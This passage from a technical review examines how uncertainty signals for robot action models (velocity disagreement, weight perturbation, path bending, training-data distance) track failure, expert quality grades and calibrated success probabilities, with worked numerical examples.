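| Unfamiliar object | always left | always right | 0 | 4 | 0 |

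The total variance is 4 in both rows. Repeated sampling from policy A gives a high value for the familiar bottle, where either movement works, and zero for the unfamiliar object, where the training data don't determine what to do. Valle and colleagues use the same weights for all their repeated runs, so the runs can only show the variety in what one model has learned to do. This makes it wrong to describe execution variability as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, as they do. Token probabilities have the same limitation.

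The variance formula can miss disagreement between policies. If policy A always goes straight ahead and policy B goes left or right at random, both have a mean of 0, so the epistemic term is 0. A definition from information theory avoids this by taking the entropy of the policies' combined predictions and subtracting the average entropy of the individual policies' predictions. In this example, the result is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit.

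The spread of a policy's sampled actions can still indirectly reflect how little it has learned about a task. In one test by Keller and colleagues, the sampled actions spread more widely on tasks the policy had never trained on, and their entropy tended to be higher for tasks with fewer demonstrations (rank correlation 0.64). After the policy had received some demonstrations of every task, the correlation fell to 0.21. A signal like this may work well at first but stop working when somebody retrains the model.

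### Comparing different versions of the model

To measure the epistemic part, an engineer has to vary the model. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, take one pretrained policy and fine-tune it twice on the same data in a different random order. The method starts both policies from the same noise, follows the path of one, and compares their velocities v₁ and v₂, the direction and speed at which each network would change the unfinished chunk:

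velocity-field disagreement = average over steps of s/(1 − s) × |v₁ − v₂|²

Time s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished chunk), the reverse of Larchenko and colleagues' convention. With ten steps, the weight s/(1 − s) rises from 0 at the first step to 9 at the last, so disagreement about a nearly finished chunk counts most. The full score also swaps the roles of the two policies and averages over several noise samples. If both policies have learned to pass the bottle on either side, they have the same velocities, so their disagreement is zero.

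In simulation, Römer and colleagues computed the disagreement on the first images of ten long tasks. It correlated with failure more strongly than any of the six alternatives did, with rank correlations of 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 for three policies. They call this calibration, but a rank correlation only shows whether harder tasks get higher scores. Turning a score into a probability takes further work. As a failure detector, the method had a balanced accuracy of 72% across simulated and real tasks, compared with 64% for the best competitor and 50% for guessing.

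A weakness of the method is that two policies fine-tuned from the same base share all of the base's errors, so they can agree on a mistake. Using more policies helps somewhat, raising balanced accuracy on the real robot from 73% with two policies to 78% with four.

Lee and Har avoid training a second policy and disturb the weights of the one they have. They add a random matrix

ΔW = (σ/√d) A Bᵀ

to selected weight matrices, where A and B are tall, narrow matrices of random numbers, d is the number of inputs, and σ sets the strength. The narrow matrices keep the memory cost low. The starting noise stays the same for all versions, so any difference between their chunks comes from the weights. The robot follows the undisturbed model, and the variance across all five versions is the signal.

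They tested this with π0.5 on 6,000 simulated rollouts in which objects had moved, changed appearance or appeared in a new setting. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Their method averaged 0.866, against 0.814 for sampling with fixed weights, and scored higher in all twelve groups of tasks. Both methods used five chunks and the same variance formula, so the comparison is fair. Sampling still predicts failure fairly well, even though its theoretical label is wrong.

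Lee and Har tested their method on a real arm that had been trained to pick up a green cup but was given a black one. The method had an AUROC of 0.862, lower than the 0.948 of a detector that only measured how unfamiliar the model's internal representation was. The strength of the disturbance also needs tuning. The best value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm, where 0.3 lowered the AUROC to 0.40, worse than guessing. The method needs no training, but tuning it requires collecting failures. Lee and Har used 30 real rollouts, ten of them failures.

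A more principled option is to estimate which weights are consistent with the training data. The Laplace approximation uses a bell curve around the trained weights, which is wide in directions that hardly affect the training loss. Engineers usually apply it only to the last layer to keep the computation manageable. They then have to carry the uncertainty through every step from noise to action. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies an error in BayesDiff, an established method for doing this.

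Suppose the model takes T steps, each covering 1/T of the way, and a plausible change in the weights shifts the velocity by e. The model uses the same weights throughout, so the shifts add up to T × e/T = e, with a variance of e². BayesDiff in effect draws new weights at every step, so the shifts partly cancel and the variance is T × (e/T)² = e²/T. Using more steps to compute the action more carefully therefore pushes the reported uncertainty toward zero. In a small example with 100 steps, BayesDiff gave one forty-sixth of the correct variance. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues' method, which tracks how the unfinished chunk depends on the weights, came within 1% of the correct variance. On three sets of robot tasks, it matched or outperformed several other estimators.

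### The shape of the flow

Some methods get a signal from a single chunk. The idea behind them is easiest to see in the ideal case. If only one chunk a* is possible, the velocity at any unfinished chunk x points straight at it:

v = (a* − x)/(1 − s)

Every path from noise to action is then a straight line at constant speed. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, prove this and use the bending of the actual path as a measure of uncertainty:

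bending = n × (sum of |vₜ − vₜ₋₁|) / (sum of |vₜ|)

where n is the number of steps. Four velocities of (1, 0) give 0. If the path turns halfway, with velocities (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), the result is 4 × 1.41/4 = 1.41. The model computes these velocities anyway, so the signal costs almost nothing.

Bending correlated positively with the spread of repeated samples in all twelve combinations of model and task set that Rao and colleagues tried, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.83. It can therefore substitute for sampling and takes less computation, but it has the same ambiguity. Paths bend both when there are two good plans and when the scene is unfamiliar, and the amount of bending doesn't show which is the cause.

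At a target false-alarm rate of 10%, bending detected 69% of failures on average across nine settings, one of them a real two-armed robot. SAFE, a detector trained on labelled successes and failures, detected 64%. But SAFE was trained on only 32 rollouts, and in one setting it detected far more failures than bending did (83% against 49%). Many false alarms came from runs in which the robot stalled or fumbled and then recovered. These alarms count as errors for a failure detector, but a grader of execution quality might well mark those runs down too.

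Bending can also indicate the source of a problem. When somebody covered the camera on the real robot's left wrist, the left arm's bending value rose from 0.057 to an average of 0.095, while the right arm's value barely changed.

Ben-Ami and colleagues look at the neighbourhood of the path instead. They take the chunk when it is 90% finished and measure whether nearby unfinished chunks would end up in the same place. For a chunk of D numbers, the remaining variance is

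(1 − s)²/s × [D + (1 − s) × div v]

where div v, the divergence, adds up how fast each component of the velocity changes when its own coordinate changes. In the ideal case, div v is −D/(1 − s), the bracket is zero and so is the variance. If the neighbouring paths draw together less strongly, the variance is positive.

For the moka pots, this number rose only a little, because it measures the spread around the chosen plan and excludes the choice of pot. Ben-Ami and colleagues used it to decide how many actions to carry out before computing a new chunk. The robot succeeded in 75% of attempts at the moka task, the same as with sampling, and made 14.7% fewer decisions. On a harder set of tasks with displaced objects, it succeeded in 49.2% of attempts, against 48.7% with sampling and 47.2% with a fixed horizon of ten actions. These gains are small, and choosing a horizon tests the signal only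 indirectly. The method removes one harmless source of variation, but it doesn't measure uncertainty due to limited training, because the model's weights are fixed.

Developers can instead train the model to output a variance along with each velocity, as in *LM-X* (2026). For a velocity error e, the training loss is

½ × e²/variance + ½ × ln(variance)

which is lowest when the variance equals e². The network therefore learns to output a large variance wherever demonstrations are hard to predict. *LM-X* is open about the limits of this: the learned variance does not isolate epistemic uncertainty or certify safety in unfamiliar situations.

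### Distance from the training data

Keller and colleagues leave the actions out altogether and ask how close the current situation is to anything in the training data. They run the training observations through the frozen policy, store its internal representations, and compare each new representation z with the stored ones. Similarity falls with distance:

k(z, z′) = exp(−|z − z′|²/2ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how far similarity extends. With a single stored observation, the uncertainty is 1 − k²/(1 + λ), where λ is a small constant such as 0.001. It is close to 0 at the stored observation, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ, and practically 1 at a distance of 3ℓ. With many stored observations, a matrix version of the formula (the variance of a Gaussian process) avoids counting near-duplicates as separate evidence.

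On ten simulated tasks, the better of two versions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with failure, against 0.75 for velocity-field disagreement, and it needed only one policy. Keller and colleagues also counted how many demonstrations of each task the policy had seen, and this far simpler measure had a correlation of 0.82. The task-level test therefore mainly measures how well a signal identifies which tasks were in the training data. Within a single task, both kinds of signal predicted failure from the starting scene only weakly, with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5.

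That result also changes how to interpret the correlations reported by Römer and colleagues, who used the same kind of test. The signals can still be useful, because no demonstration count is available for a new task in a new kitchen. But a robot that can distinguish familiar from unfamiliar tasks may still be unable to tell whether a particular attempt is good.

Separate stores for each camera and for the instruction can show which input is unfamiliar. This fails when each input is familiar but the combination is new, such as when the instruction names objects that aren't in the scene. Detecting a new combination requires the representation the network forms after combining its inputs.

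The method measures a kind of epistemic uncertainty, because its score falls only when the training data grow. But it has no access to what the policy learned from those data. A low score means that the policy trained on something similar, even if it never learned to do the task. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the policy will perform worse. Keller and colleagues found that mild noise in the camera images raised the wrist camera's score without any measurable loss of success. Other changes that the method detected almost perfectly had effects ranging from a drop in success rate of less than 20 percentage points to complete failure.

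### Computing time

A confidence signal can stop a robot only if it arrives in time, so the table gives the time each method adds to one decision. The teams used different models and hardware, which means only large differences are useful for comparing methods.

| Signal | Added time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Token formulas | 0.013 to 0.153 s | Valle and colleagues |
| Command differences | about 0.11 s | Valle and colleagues |
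| Repeated inference, 4 samples | 1.06 to 2.94 s | Valle and colleagues |
| Entropy of 20 sampled chunks | 0.51 s | Ben-Ami and colleagues |
| Spread around one chunk | 0.14 s | Ben-Ami and colleagues |
| Velocity-field disagreement, 2 policies | 0.03 to 0.09 s | Römer and colleagues |
| Velocity-field disagreement, 4 policies | 0.25 s | Römer and colleagues |

Valle and colleagues conclude that repeated inference is too slow for real robots. It was too slow in their set-up, where the extra runs took three to four times as long as the original one, but they loaded a separate copy of the model for each run. Ben-Ami and colleagues drew 20 chunks in 0.58 seconds, compared with 0.07 seconds for one, probably because a graphics card can process many samples together. Speed is therefore a weaker objection to repeated sampling than what it measures. The 0.11 seconds for command differences is surprisingly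 long for a few subtractions, and better software could presumably reduce it to almost nothing.

Preparing a confidence signal can take more computing time than running it. Velocity-field disagreement requires a second policy, which must be fine-tuned alongside the first in every round. In Keller and colleagues' comparison over repeated rounds of training, disagreement added about 44 minutes of GPU time per round, while their faster version added one minute.

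### Certain action, uncertain outcome

All these signals describe actions or inputs rather than outcomes. In one failure that Rao and colleagues examined, the robot was told to turn off a stove burner but turned on a different one. The bending signal stayed low throughout. The model had misinterpreted the instruction, and under that interpretation the next movement was clear, so drawing more samples would have produced the same movement. Varying the weights might have helped if some versions had interpreted the instruction correctly, but not if they all made the same mistake.

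The moka pots are the reverse case, where the robot has a wide choice of actions and the choice does not affect success. The task's tolerance also matters. If sampled chunks differ by three millimetres at the fingertips, the robot can still pick up a bowl, but it may fail to press a small microwave button. Failures on such buttons were among those the bending signal missed. A signal measured in units of movement does not show how precise the movement needs to be.

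Small risks also add up over a run. If a job takes 40 chunks, each with a 98% chance of being good enough, and the robot can't recover from a bad one, it finishes the job only 45% of the time. A robot that can recover will do better, so the chance of success depends on its ability to correct mistakes as well as on its confidence in each step.

Finally, part of the outcome is determined after the robot starts. Keller and colleagues ran the same policy three times from each of 500 starting scenes. For the policies that had seen at least some demonstrations of every task, 44% of the variation in success was between repeated runs from the same scene. The robot had the same first images and instruction in those runs, so no signal computed from them could have predicted which runs would fail.

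## How well the signals track expert grades

Valle and colleagues used their 908 graded successes to test whether a robot's confidence signals track the judgement of people who watched it work. They tested the eight uncertainty metrics and five measures of the arm's path separately for each of the twelve combinations of model and task, then compared the successes in each grade with failed runs.

### From a run to a rank

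Each signal has a value at every step but a run has only one grade, so the team averaged each signal over the run. Averaging removes brief fluctuations, but it also hides brief events. If instability rises from 1 to 5 for ten steps of a 200-step run while the robot drops a can, the average rises only from 1 to 1.2.

They then computed Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, by ranking the runs once by signal and once by grade, then taking the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Tied runs share the average of their ranks. Here are five invented runs.

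| Run | Grade | Grade rank | Instability | Instability rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | High | 1.5 | 0.3 | 3 |
| C | Medium | 3 | 0.2 | 2 |
| D | Low | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| E | Low | 4.5 | 0.4 | 4 |

The correlation, ρ, is 0.79. If B and C swapped instability values, the signal would sort the grades perfectly, but ρ would be only 0.95 because runs that share a grade have different instability values. The maximum possible ρ falls as more runs share one grade. A positive ρ means that better runs had lower uncertainty or a steadier path. The team calls a correlation above 0.49 strong, 0.29 to 0.49 moderate, and 0.10 to 0.29 weak.

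### Measures of the arm's path

Four of the five path measures describe how steadily the tool moves, where the tool is the point between the gripper's fingertips. Three apply first, second and third differences to its measured position and orientation, and so capture changes in position, velocity and acceleration. The fourth is root-mean-square jerk:

RMS jerk = √(average of |jerk|² over the run)

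Squaring gives sudden jolts more weight. If each of ten steps has a jerk of 1, the RMS is 1. If nine steps have no jerk and one has a jerk of 10, the average is still 1, but the RMS is 3.2.

The fifth measures progress towards the goal. Before the robot grasps the object, d is the tool's distance to the object plus its distance to the target. After the grasp, d is only the distance to the target. The score at each step is

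½ × (1 + (dₜ − dₜ₋₁)/d_max)

where d_max is the largest possible distance. A score below 0.5 means that the tool came closer.

### The correlations

The table gives ρ for three of the metrics. Top-token uncertainty comes from the model's probabilities, action velocity instability from second differences of the commands, and tool velocity instability from second differences of the tool's path.

| Task | Model | Graded runs | Top-token | Action velocity | Tool velocity |
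|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | OpenVLA | 32 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Pick up | π0 | 161 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Pick up | SpatialVLA | 191 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Move near | OpenVLA | 69 | −0.09 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Move near | π0 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Move near | SpatialVLA | 104 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Put in | OpenVLA | 9 | −0.62 | −0.39 | 0.39 |
| Put in | π0 | 72 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
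| Put in | SpatialVLA | 42 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Put on | OpenVLA | 6 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Put on | π0 | 93 | −0.66 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Put on | SpatialVLA | 69 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

Action velocity instability had a correlation with expert grades of 0.83 for π0 on "pick up" (plausible range roughly 0.78 to 0.88, allowing for sampling error), 0.61 for SpatialVLA on the same task (0.51 to 0.69) and 0.18 for OpenVLA on "move near" (−0.07 to 0.41). The OpenVLA range includes zero, so that result is compatible with no relationship. The gap between π0 and SpatialVLA is partly due to how the grades were distributed. SpatialVLA received high grades in 132 of 191 runs, so the maximum correlation for even a perfect signal was 0.81, compared with 0.91 for π0.

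Valle and colleagues recommend action velocity instability and action acceleration instability, and count moderate or strong correlations in eight of the twelve combinations. In their results table, the correlation for the full version of each metric is above 0.29 in only seven, including the one with six runs. Among the ten combinations with more than nine runs, the correlation is above 0.29 in six for action velocity instability, seven for top-token uncertainty and eight for tool velocity instability. Action velocity instability has the highest single correlation, but tool velocity instability, which the team recommends as its quality metric, is more consistent.

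The team also computed each difference-based metric for position alone and for orientation alone. Orientation often gave the higher correlation, particularly on "pick up". But for π0 on that task, the full version of action velocity instability had a correlation of 0.83, higher than position (0.67) or orientation (0.72) alone. Only the full version includes the gripper command. A gripper that keeps opening and closing has often dropped or missed the object, and graders mark down both, so the 0.83 may partly reflect failed grasps. On "move near", the full version had the lowest correlation, at 0.13, compared with 0.36 for position and 0.44 for orientation. Graders penalised drops there too, so failed grasps can't be the whole explanation.

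Repeated inference tracked expert grades better than the team's advice against it suggests. For π0, the only model whose output varied on all four tasks, the correlations were 0.36, 0.20, −0.08 and 0.68. The paper treats only the 0.36 as statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.68 over 93 runs would very rarely arise by chance.

### When the sign flips

For π0 on the "put on" task, top-token uncertainty had a correlation of −0.66 with quality, and action velocity instability had a correlation of +0.77. The better runs had steadier commands but less certain tokens. With 93 runs, neither correlation is likely to be due to chance.

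The tokens come from π0's language head, which does not control the arm and outputs five tokens, fewer than the seven numbers in an action. There was no strong reason to expect their probabilities to track quality in either direction, but on "pick up" they did so in the expected direction, with a correlation of 0.60. The two tasks used different robots and separately fine-tuned versions of π0. On "put on", entropy computed from the same probabilities had a correlation of +0.37, so the sign depended on the formula used.

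An engineer who knew about a correlation of −0.66 could still use the signal by reversing it. But finding the sign of the correlation requires graded runs from the robot and task in question. Without them, an engineer who assumed that high token probability meant good work would have put the most trust in π0's worst successful runs.

### Agreement that comes from the rubric

Under the rubric, experts give higher grades to motion "without hesitation" and lower grades to abrupt movements and pauses. Differences between successive commands measure much the same thing, as do the tool's velocity, acceleration and jerk, so some agreement between these metrics and the grades was guaranteed.

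The correlations are still useful because the graders saw only the videos and instructions. They show that simple software can measure part of what specialists notice, which would help with grading thousands of runs automatically. They are much weaker evidence that a robot's uncertainty leads to poor execution, since an arm may jerk for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned.

Token probabilities provide a fairer test because nobody can see them on a video. Tokens control the arm in both SpatialVLA and OpenVLA. For SpatialVLA, top-token uncertainty had correlations of 0.55, 0.42, 0.57 and 0.33 with the grades. OpenVLA had enough successes for only two tasks, with correlations of 0.44 and −0.09. This is reasonable evidence that internal uncertainty tracks execution quality for SpatialVLA, and mixed evidence for OpenVLA.

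Even for SpatialVLA, uncertainty may correlate with lower grades because it makes the arm jerk, which graders penalise. Researchers could test whether token probabilities add information beyond visible motion by comparing equally smooth runs and checking whether the less certain ones still receive lower grades. *Results of Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Visual Language Action-enabled Robots* (2025), a public data package, contains the study's results and links to its code, so other teams can attempt this check.

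Smoothness also leaves out much of what people see. Liu and colleagues tested their trained AI judge on real-robot runs with different inputs. Its scores correlated with their tuned quality formula at 0.54 when it received only a summary of joint motion, 0.81 with video alone and 0.84 with both. The runs included failures, so these figures are not directly comparable with the correlations among successes, but the video contained information that the joint summary did not.

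The "move near" task has a similar gap. Valle and colleagues removed the runs graded low because the object ended up in the wrong orientation, then recomputed the correlations. For π0, the correlation for changes in tool position rose from 0.41 to 0.52. They report that most metrics then correlated strongly for both π0 and SpatialVLA, but by their own threshold of 0.49, only a handful did for π0 and none did for SpatialVLA. The object's final orientation explains part of the weak result on this task, but not most of it.

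### Many tests and small samples

Counting all variants, the study contains 25 metrics and 290 correlations. The team counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.05, without adjusting for the number of tests. If no metric were related to quality, about 14 or 15 of the 290 correlations would still pass by chance. The results for "pick up" are far too strong to be explained this way, but isolated moderate results deserve less trust.

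With a small sample, a metric can match expert grades by chance. OpenVLA had six runs on "put on", two each graded high, medium and low. Three position-only metrics sorted these runs perfectly, giving a correlation of 0.96, the highest possible with these grades. A random number would do the same once in 90 tries. With two dozen metrics, many of them nearly identical, one or two perfect scores are not very surprising. Valle and colleagues set aside OpenVLA's results on "put in" and "put on" for this reason.

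The best metric also varied, with eight different metrics or variants coming first across the ten larger combinations, including token entropy, changes in the tool's orientation and progress towards the goal. The team chose its recommended metrics after seeing all these results and did not test them on new runs, so the metrics will probably perform somewhat worse in future.

### Comparing each grade with failures

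All the correlations so far leave out failed runs. An operator watching a robot doesn't yet know whether the run will succeed, so the signals also have to be informative when it fails. Valle and colleagues therefore compared the successes in each grade with the failures using Â₁₂, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0 means every success had lower uncertainty than every failure, 0.5 means no separation, and values above 0.5 mean successes tended to have higher uncertainty.

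In the table, the last column combines the three grades, weighted by the number of runs in each.

| Model and task | Signal | High | Medium | Low | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, pick up | Action velocity | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| π0, pick up | Top-token | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| SpatialVLA, pick up | Action velocity | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| SpatialVLA, pick up | Top-token | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
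| π0, put on | Action velocity | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| π0, put on | Top-token | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| OpenVLA, move near | Action velocity | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| OpenVLA, move near | Top-token | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

On the "pick up" task, nearly all metrics separated high-quality runs from failures for π0 and SpatialVLA. Few metrics separated low-quality runs from failures on any task. The team concludes that lower-quality successes look more like failures, which supports its argument against relying on success rates alone.

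For π0 on "pick up", the low-quality successes were less steady than the failures in 66% of comparisons. In steadiness, failures fell between medium- and low-quality successes, so an alarm based on unsteady commands would tend to stop low-quality successes before it stopped failures. When failures are compared with all successes, action velocity instability has an AUROC of only 0.56 for detecting failure (1 − 0.44), although it had the study's best correlation with grades outside the six-run sample. Top-token uncertainty had a lower correlation with the grades but an AUROC of 0.78.

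In the small ranking test by Navasardyan and colleagues, the retry count also matched the reviewer much better among successes (0.78) than over all runs (0.19). Robometer, a learned model that scores robot videos, matched the reviewer much better over all runs (0.73) than among successes (0.22).

### Progress towards the goal

Progress towards the goal separated successes from failures better than any other metric. For π0, Â₁₂ ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 across all tasks and grades. Valle and colleagues point out that this follows from the definition, since a successful run ends with the tool close to the target and a failed one usually does not.

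Averaging strengthens the effect. When software adds up the changes in distance over a run, every intermediate distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. For a run with T steps, the average score is

½ × (1 + (d_last − d_first)/((T − 1) × d_max))

The average depends only on the starting distance, the final distance and the length of the run. A robot that starts at half the maximum distance and reaches the target after 100 changes averages 0.4975, while one that never moves averages 0.5. The difference is tiny, but rank-based tests ignore the size of differences, so the average can still separate the two groups almost perfectly.

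The metric is thus close to a second success check and measures little of what happened on the way. A robot that carries an object straight to its target gets the same average as one that drops it twice, if both start and finish at the same distances in the same number of steps. This helps explain the poor correlations with grades, such as −0.39 for SpatialVLA on "move near" and −0.22 for π0 on "put on". The metric is also hard to use outside a simulator, because a robot may have to move away from its goal to get around an obstacle, and computing the metric requires the goal's location.

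### The robot that never moved

In many of OpenVLA's failures, the robot hardly moved, possibly because the model had not found the object, so these attempts scored as excellent on every motion-based metric. On "move near", OpenVLA's successes, whatever their grade, were less steady than its failures in about 70% of comparisons, so an alarm based on action velocity instability would have been worse than guessing at detecting failures.

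OpenVLA's successes on this task also had higher top-token uncertainty than its failures in about 60% of comparisons. A model can assign high probability to keeping the robot still, so low uncertainty does not necessarily indicate success.

The minimum-motion threshold that Valle and colleagues propose would detect a robot that never starts. With SpatialVLA, however, many failing robots began the task, then got stuck or hit something early on, while successful robots usually got stuck only after finishing. Because the metrics average over the whole run, the failing robots' long standstill at the end lowered their instability scores, and medium-quality successes on "move near" scored as less steady than failures in 71% of comparisons. The failing robots had moved, so a minimum for the whole run might not detect them. The software would have to check for motion throughout the run and also detect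 when the task was complete, since a robot should stop then.

### Follow-ups in 2026

*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) comes closest to a replication. It recomputed seven of the eight uncertainty metrics on new runs, but compared them with success and failure rather than expert grades. The table gives the AUROC for detecting failure.

| Signal | π0, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | π0, real arm |
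|---|---|---|---|
| Top-token | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Entropy | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Action velocity | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

The simulated tests had 600 runs per model on LIBERO's object tasks, and the real arm completed 240 runs. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that computes continuous actions directly, failed only 26 times, so its figures could be off by about 0.1. The best metric again depended on the model, and also on the set-up. For π0, action velocity instability detected failure well here, while top-token uncertainty was no better than guessing. The pattern was the reverse on Valle and colleagues' "pick up" task.

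One likely reason is that the robot in the newer study carried out only the first action of each chunk before computing a new chunk from fresh noise. Disagreement between chunks therefore appeared directly in the commands, and Lyu and colleagues attribute the strong results of the instability metrics on π0 to this variation. A change in the control software can thus alter what a metric measures, even if the formula stays the same.

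Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, tested the practice of averaging over a whole run. With OpenVLA on four sets of LIBERO tasks, average entropy had an AUROC of 0.85 on tasks about spatial arrangement but 0.47 on long tasks. Averaging over every 70-step stretch and keeping the highest result raised these figures to 0.91 and 0.70. Using the single highest entropy value did worse than the whole-run average, because successful runs also have brief, harmless spikes. On the long tasks, stretches of about 2.5 to 4.5 seconds worked best. The same change might improve correlations with grades, since a drop or a missed grasp also takes a few seconds.

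The results give less support to the idea that wavering commands indicate uncertainty. A search procedure set the weight given to moments when a command reversed direction. It put nearly all the weight on reversals for two sets of tasks, and nearly all of it on steady moments for the other two.

Some of the original team have also worked on replacing the graders. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash apply the same rubric to 1,032 of the videos, half of them failures. Each model's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the accuracy of its verdicts, so it could not be used to identify which verdicts needed a human check. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) avoids grades by changing the input and checking how the robot's trajectory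 responds. In tests with five VLA models, this method detected several kinds of failure, including some in runs that completed the task.

None of these four papers repeats the comparison between the robots' signals and expert grades, so the evidence on how well the two match still comes from one set of simulated runs with three models.

### The case for using the metrics anyway

Valle and colleagues accept that no metric works everywhere. They ask engineers to analyse the metrics for their own model before relying on them, and warn against applying the results to very different models, tasks or physical robots without further validation. This is good advice, but following it requires a set of graded runs for each model and task, and probably a new set whenever the model or its control software changes.

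They also expect the metrics to become more useful as policies improve, because successes and failures will then look more distinct. The newer results only partly support this. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 574 of 600 runs, and its token probabilities separated the few failures from the successes well. But action velocity instability, one of the two recommended uncertainty metrics, performed at chance level on the same runs.

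For testing, the team suggests applying a threshold to path measures when nobody has written a success check. It also suggests using software to search for scenes that raise uncertainty or lower quality, since these may expose weaknesses that a pass or fail result doesn't show. The search seems the safer use, because a person can watch the scenes it finds, so a misleading metric would mostly waste time. But a search for unsteady motion would favour scenes in which the robot fumbles and miss those in which it freezes.

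The team also proposes monitoring robots while they work, so that software could start a recovery or call a person when uncertainty gets too high. Most of the metrics are fast enough for this. But the correlations come from averages over finished runs, while a monitor has only the steps so far. An average that ranks completed runs well may still give no warning before a failure.

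## Calibrating confidence against task success

A signal can rank runs correctly without giving the operator a probability of success. If it reads 0.9 on one run and 0.7 on another, the first is more likely to succeed, but both could still be likely to fail. To act on the number itself, the operator needs it to be calibrated.

### Calibration, correlation and discrimination

Let C be the confidence that a robot states for a rollout, and let Y be 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it fails. The confidence is perfectly calibrated if

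P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every value of c.

A robot's confidence is calibrated when it matches the robot's success rate, so that 80% of the rollouts given 80% confidence succeed. Calibration applies to groups of rollouts, because a single failure can't show that 80% was wrong. It also depends on which rollouts are in the group. An 80% estimate may be accurate in the kitchen where engineers tested the robot but far too high in the kitchen next door.

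A high rank correlation between confidence and expert grades is no evidence of calibration, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the confidence values. The same is true of AUROC, which measures how well confidence discriminates between failures and successes. If an engineer divides every confidence by ten, both metrics stay the same, but a rollout with a stated 90% chance of success now has a stated 9% chance.

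A robot that succeeds in 60% of its rollouts and assigns each one a 60% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help an operator who has time to watch only one of two rollouts choose between them. A second robot assigns 30% to every rollout that succeeds and 20% to every rollout that fails. It ranks its rollouts perfectly, and an alarm that goes off below 25% would catch every failure. But its probabilities are all wrong, because every rollout at 30% succeeds and every rollout at 20% fails.

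*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of predicting success for the flow-based model π0.5. One predictor gave every rollout the same score, the success rate from an earlier set of rollouts. It had the lowest calibration error, 0.017, but its AUROC was 0.500, so it was no better than chance at distinguishing successful rollouts from failed ones. The paper's own method had a calibration error of 0.062 and an AUROC of 0.876.

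### Scoring ten rollouts

Three scores are common in this literature. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), an engineer sorts N rollouts into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate:

ECE = Σ (rollouts in group / N) × |success rate − average confidence|

The Brier score and log loss need no groups:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

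log loss = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ)]

Lower is better for all three. Here are ten invented rollouts, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6.

| Confidence | Outcome | Rollouts | Squared error of each | Log penalty of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Success | 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | Failure | 1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.6 | Success | 2 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | Failure | 3 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

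The first group succeeded 80% of the time, 0.1 below its stated confidence of 0.9, and the second succeeded 40% of the time, 0.2 below its stated confidence of 0.6. Each group holds half the rollouts, so the ECE is 0.15. The squared errors over the ten rollouts add up to 2.25, for a Brier score of 0.225, and the log loss is 0.65. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the robot had stated 0.99 instead of 0.9 before the failure in the first group, the squared error would have risen from 0.81 to 0.98, but the log penalty would have doubled from 2.3 to 4.6.

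The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard split of the score into two parts. The first part measures calibration as the average squared gap between confidence and success rate, here ½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.2² = 0.025. The second is the uncertainty that remains within each group, ½ × 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.20. This second part is small only if the confidence separates rollouts into groups that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

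The next table scores four sets of statements about the same ten rollouts.

| Statements | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.6, as above | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| The same groups, corrected to 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 before successes, 0.2 before failures | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The robot with the perfect ranking has the worst ECE, Brier score and log loss of the four, but a simple correction that changed 0.3 to 1 and 0.2 to 0 would make its confidence the most useful. No such correction can help the robot whose confidence is always 0.6, because that value doesn't distinguish one rollout from another.

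### Token confidence before the first movement

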